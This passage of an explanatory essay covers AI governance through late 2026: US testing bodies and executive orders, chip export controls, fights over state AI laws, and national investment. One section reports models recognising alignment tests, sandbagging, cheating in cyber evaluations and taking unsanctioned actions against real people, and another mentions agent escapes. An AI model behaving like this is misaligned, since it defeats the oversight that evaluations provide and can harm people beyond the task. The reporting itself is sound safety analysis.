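President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Kelly left the following month and later joined Anthropic. In June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI, which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The testing continued. CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then took the announcement down, CIO Dive reported.

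CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its work. In spring 2026 the administration removed the director, Collin Burns, after realising he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in a legal battle, according to a Washington Post story cited by MeriTalk. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

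*Senators Grill NIST Director Nominee* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Raman promised senators in March to "enable an era of maximum American innovation". In TIME's *Arvind Raman* (2026), he says of CAISI, "We are not regulatory by any means." Kelly's institute had no regulatory powers either. She and Raman differ mainly in how they justify the work. Kelly treated safety as the goal and expected innovation to follow from it, while Raman presents the tests, including those for dangerous abilities, as a service that helps companies move faster.

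On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several departments 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure fix weaknesses early. If a company planned to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, government testing could begin on 1 September.

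The order expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licences or permits. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May after David Sacks advised delay. TechTarget noted that the earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days of access.

This is a considerable change for an administration that came to office attacking AI regulation. But the order covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was much better at helping design a pathogen than at hacking would not qualify. It also gives NIST only a consulting role and doesn't mention CAISI. The White House finished the framework in early August without publishing the details, so outsiders can't check how high the threshold is or which companies have agreed to take part.

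### Testing that depends on consent

Critics of the order want Congress to go further. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed it in Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) and asked lawmakers to make its protections mandatory. Critics worry that a company with something to hide can decline to take part, or cooperate on easy questions and refuse the hard ones. Britain's failed request for the weights is an example of the latter. Irving has acknowledged that his own institute wants to preserve its relationships with the companies because it relies on them for access. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but in May 2026 the institute still had no regulatory power.

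The voluntary approach gave Britain access to models within months, when a law might have taken years, and developers have strengthened safeguards after the AI Security Institute broke them. It is less clear how much the companies disclose. The Star reports that the testers get no information about how companies train their top models, while the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be true if companies discuss their methods in general terms but withhold the details.

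Carson's side has the better argument about the worst case, because voluntary access is most likely to fail with the company that most needs testing. But a legal right to test is of little use without staff who can do the testing. The European Union's AI Office has such a right, yet its safety unit is less than half the size of the technical staff in London. Legal powers would also do little about open-weight models from abroad. Britain and CAISI needed no permission to test Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, once its developer had published it, but by then no government could have recalled it.

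### Models that recognise tests

Legal powers would not solve another problem. A model may behave well because it suspects that someone is testing it. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

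A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic has tried to measure when it does act on it by having an investigator examine the model's internal activity and a judge score how far awareness of a test shaped an actual choice. For Mythos 5.2, the score was high in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, as the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Without that information, it is hard to know how far to discount a good result.

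The problem is worse for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, because a model that completes a 32-step attack has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the setting. Ability tests can still mislead if a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute has tried out ten methods for detecting it. The institute also reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the same month, models in its cyber tests took unsanctioned actions against real people outside the test, though without causing real-world harm.

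The tests are therefore more useful for deciding when to worry than for approving a release. A law requiring every model to pass an evaluation could make people overconfident that models are safe unless the science of evaluation improves.

### Principles, commitments and public deliberation

Alondra Nelson, another official on the lists, led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Its five principles are that AI systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, protect privacy, come with notice and an explanation, and leave people a human alternative. Nelson's approach started from harms that AI was already causing. The blueprint was not legally binding, but it described protections that legislators could write into law.

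Arati Prabhakar, who took over the White House science office that October, worked more directly with the companies. She argued that the country had to manage AI's risks to benefit from it. In July 2023 seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models before release, protect unreleased weights and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the next year. The companies faced no penalty for breaking a promise and largely decided what counted as keeping it.

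Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but thought the public should help decide what to do about AI. Tang promoted Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and can't reply to each other. Software groups the voters by their answers and identifies statements with support across the groups. In March 2024 Tang's ministry invited people by text message to discuss online fraud, including advertisements with faked celebrities, and about 450 took part in small video groups. Taiwan's legislature passed a law that summer making platforms more responsible for fraudulent advertisements. Of the voluntary exercises here, this one has the clearest path to a binding rule, though fraud is an unusually easy subject to agree on.

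At the United Nations, Amandeep Singh Gill has focused on which countries take part in governing AI. He helped set up an advisory body that found 118 countries belonged to none of the seven main international efforts to govern AI. In its 2024 report, the body recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments, and the General Assembly agreed to create both in August 2025. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who runs the UN's telecommunications agency and its yearly AI for Good summit, is more sceptical than Hogarth or Tang that AI could cause human extinction. She told the 2025 summit that the biggest risk was the rush to put AI everywhere without understanding what it would do to people and the planet. Much of her agency's work aims to connect the more than two billion people who still have no internet access.

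## Chips, investment and the dispute over light regulation

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. The US government can therefore slow AI development abroad by restricting chip exports. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, used this power, and so has the Trump administration. At home, though, Trump's advisers want government to leave AI developers mostly alone, and David Sacks has argued for this more prominently than any other official on TIME's lists.

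### How the chip controls work

A company needs a US government licence to sell an advanced AI chip to China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, identifies these chips mainly by a score called total processing performance. This is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The strictest controls begin at 4,800. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Nvidia can't avoid them by shipping from Taiwan.

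Raimondo's department issued the first of these rules in October 2022, to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons and surveillance programmes. Nvidia responded with versions for China that exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which put them just under one of the limits. A year later the department rewrote the limits to cover those versions. In December 2023 Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit so that China could use it for AI, she would "control it the very next day".

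She also restricted purchases through third countries. Since November 2023 sellers have needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the buyer is, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The same round of rules extended controls on chipmaking machinery to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

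Raimondo's last big rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, went much further, requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, for the weights of the most capable closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The stated aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted security conditions. Raimondo already had doubts about how much the controls could achieve, telling the Wall Street Journal in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that out-innovating it mattered more.

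### What the Trump administration kept, dropped and added

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chips going to China (2022, tightened 2023) | Kept, but since January 2026 officials consider Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming refusal |
| Licences for Chinese-owned companies in other countries (2023) | Kept, and restated in May 2026 |
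| AI Diffusion Rule, including controls on model weights (January 2025) | Unenforced from May 2025, mostly repealed in November 2026 |
| Licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Added in November 2026, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers |
| Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely | Added in November 2026 |

The H200 decision was a considerable concession, because the chip computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, sellers must certify that American customers have enough supply, submit the chips for testing in the United States and check who will use them, including any remote users. When Trump announced the change in December 2025, he said the government would take 25% of the proceeds.

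The remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented computing power. Previously, a Chinese developer could train a model on chips in Malaysia, for example, without importing any. Now a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or another embargoed country, or have a parent company there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million. One H100 scores 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, these would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule leaves Chinese companies enough rented power to run or adjust models, but not to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

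Linked data centres count as one. A developer might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, but training one large model that way is difficult. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. The bureau disclosed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to act. The disclosure is unusual for a regulator and suggests the Commerce Department was not the main force behind the change.

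### Sacks's argument

Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's AI and cryptocurrency "czar" in January 2025 while remaining a partner at his firm, Craft Ventures. He argues that Congress should set one light national standard for AI and stop states from going further. The administration's AI Action Plan, which he co-signed in July 2025, says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Sacks argues that regulation helps China by slowing American developers, and that differing state laws increase the burden because a company that sells nationwide has to follow all of them.

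At a White House ceremony in December 2025, he said that states were considering more than 1,000 AI bills and had passed over 100. "You've got 50 states running in 50 different directions," he said (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). He made an exception for laws that protect children. He also distrusts people who warn about catastrophe. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening governments into rules that would hurt its smaller competitors.

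Sacks left the czar post in March 2026, when he reached the time limit for a part-time government employee, but he still co-chairs the president's science council. His reported advice to postpone the testing order suggests that he also still has influence with Trump. In July he cited the strong performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as evidence that restricting American developers could let China overtake them, according to TIME's *David Sacks* (2026).

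### The order against state AI laws

Pre-emption is federal action that overrides or blocks state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

The order did not cancel any state law. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that Congress can pre-empt state laws by statute, but a president generally can't do it alone. Trump instead told federal agencies to pressure the states.

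| Instruction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Justice Department to sue states over AI laws | Joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado in April 2026 |
| Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws | Missed its March deadline and had published nothing by late April |
| Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states on the list | Also missed its March deadline |
| Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws | Asked for comments on a proposed statement in July 2026 |
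| Sacks and the White House science adviser to draft a national framework | Published four pages of recommendations in March 2026, which Congress has not enacted |

The lawsuits have a weak legal basis. One theory is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden commerce between states. But in a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court held that such laws generally survive unless they deliberately favour local businesses, and Bullock notes that even supporters of the theory usually admit the AI laws don't do this. He thinks the funding threat matters more. About $21 billion is at stake, and rural states with small budgets need it more than California does. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat led Virginia legislators to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department had not yet said which laws would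 count as onerous.

Colorado also changed its law. Its 2024 act required companies to guard against AI discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department argued that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and Sacks wrote that models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. Federal pressure probably contributed, but Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act, and legislators had already delayed it once.

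California's SB 53 remains in force. A leaked draft of the order attacked the law by name and mocked the idea of catastrophic AI risk, but Trump signed a version without either passage.

Congress could still settle the matter. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would stay in force (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). That would protect much of SB 53, but someone would have to decide which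 law is stricter when one requires faster incident reports and the other requires audits. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which makes Trahan's version more likely to advance than the one Sacks wants, though Trump could veto it.

### What members of Congress have proposed

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, thinks AI companies are competing with one another for customers more than with China. In a June 2025 essay he accused them of a "fraud" on the public that could end in mass job loss, and called their talk of ethical AI "whitewash". Perrigo (2025) also quotes him in *TIME100 AI 2025* as saying that taking the threat to jobs seriously would be "good politics" for whichever party did it. Murphy clearly sees an electoral advantage here, and Sacks has investments that benefit from light regulation, but neither motive shows who is right.

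In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face "the corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

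Sanders supports his case with promises that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made to pause or stop development if they couldn't make a model safe enough. He argues that recent escapes by AI agents should have triggered those promises. His bill's definition of superintelligence is a weak point. It includes systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is hard to judge because current models far exceed most people at some tasks and fail at other, easy ones. The bill's other tests, such as whether a system can subvert a shutdown command, would be easier to apply.

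Martin Heinrich, Ted Lieu and Anna Eshoo worked on narrower bills. Heinrich, a Democratic senator from New Mexico, co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019. In May 2024 he and three colleagues recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research, and asked committees to write separate laws for different risks. Lieu, who has a computer science degree, wrote in January 2023 that he was "freaked out" by unregulated AI. But he doubted that Congress knew enough to regulate it well, and proposed an expert commission to advise lawmakers. Eshoo, who represented part of Silicon Valley, wanted developers to disclose more about their training data and their models' limitations.

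Little of this became law. The clearest success came before ChatGPT, when Heinrich and Eshoo sponsored a bill for a task force to plan shared computing power and data for researchers. Congress included it in a defence act that passed over Trump's veto in January 2021. Their later bill to make the shared resource permanent, Eshoo's disclosure bill and Lieu's bill for a commission had not passed when Eshoo retired in January 2025. Lieu also sought to prohibit AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control, and Congress adopted a weaker statement of policy on this in December 2024. The bans and pauses that Sanders wants have not passed, and Congress has enacted no general regulation of frontier models.

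### How well the race argument holds up

The United States and China are competing, and the gap is small. The AI Security Institute estimates that Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The first country to build a much more powerful system wouldn't necessarily win, because both countries would lose if nobody could control it. That is why Sanders wants a treaty. At an event he held at the Capitol, the Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi said there was no scientific evidence or practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, according to a transcript by the newsletter Pekingnology. But Zeng doesn't set Chinese policy, and neither government has agreed to a ban.

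The claim that regulation is slowing American developers has much less support. Kimi K3 is evidence that Moonshot is good at building models, but it is weak evidence about the effect of American rules. SB 53, the main American safety law in force when Kimi K3 came out, is a light burden because, as Bullock notes, every frontier developer was already publishing the kind of safety plan it requires. Moonshot, by contrast, needs state clearance before it releases a chatbot to the public. *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025), an Associated Press story published by ClickOrlando, reports that Trump praised part of China's system because Chinese companies have a single place to go for approval. That is a reason to have one regulator, which Sacks does not want.

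The strictest American proposals never took effect. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Colorado replaced its act, so nobody knows how much they would have slowed developers. Delay could also do harm when the lead is this short. A law that held back every release by a month would use up a quarter of a four-month lead, at least in what customers can use, though the developer could keep training its next model in the meantime.

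Sacks has a stronger case about the patchwork of state laws. His figure of 1,000 counts bills, most of which fail, but states enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to S&P Global. A start-up that sells hiring software in a dozen states may need legal advice on each new definition of discrimination. The problem is much smaller for catastrophic risk, because few states regulate frontier models and New York's governor had her state's law brought closer to California's before it took effect. A patchwork is a reason for Congress to pass a national law, but that law could be strict or lenient.

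The administration's chip policy also fits poorly with the race argument. If a few months' lead is worth giving up safety rules for, selling H200s to China is strange, because Chinese developers lack chips more than anything else. Sacks has answered that the sales keep China dependent on American technology and take revenue from Huawei, China's main chip designer. That could be true in the long run, but Chinese developers get the computing power immediately.

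### Building national capacity

Governments without a leading AI company have mostly tried to attract chips and investment. In the United Arab Emirates, Omar Al Olama became the world's first minister for AI in 2017. He often cites the Ottoman ban on printing as a warning against regulating a technology out of fear, and he prefers rules for particular uses of AI. Faisal Al Bannai's research council published its Falcon models as open weights, partly to prevent a few companies from controlling the technology.

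Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in Tahnoun bin Zayed's company, G42, in 2024, after G42 removed Chinese equipment to reassure Washington. In Saudi Arabia, Yasir Al-Rumayyan's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, an AI company that is building large data centres. Neither man has said much publicly about regulation. American export controls limit them more than any AI law does. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, but Gulf buyers still need licences.

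Ashwini Vaishnaw told India's parliament in April 2023 that the government was not considering a law to regulate AI. The following year the government approved a programme worth about $1.25 billion, much of it for chips that Indian start-ups and researchers can rent cheaply. In March 2024 his ministry told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models to the public, then dropped the requirement within two weeks, after start-ups objected.

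Clara Chappaz, France's AI minister until October 2025, was more concerned about who controls the data centres. Desmarais reported in *The Europeans who made Time magazine's most influential people in AI* that she criticised "sovereignty washing" by American cloud companies. The worry is that a service can keep its data in France and advertise itself as sovereign while its American owner remains subject to American law. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee the company would never hand French data to American authorities without France's agreement.
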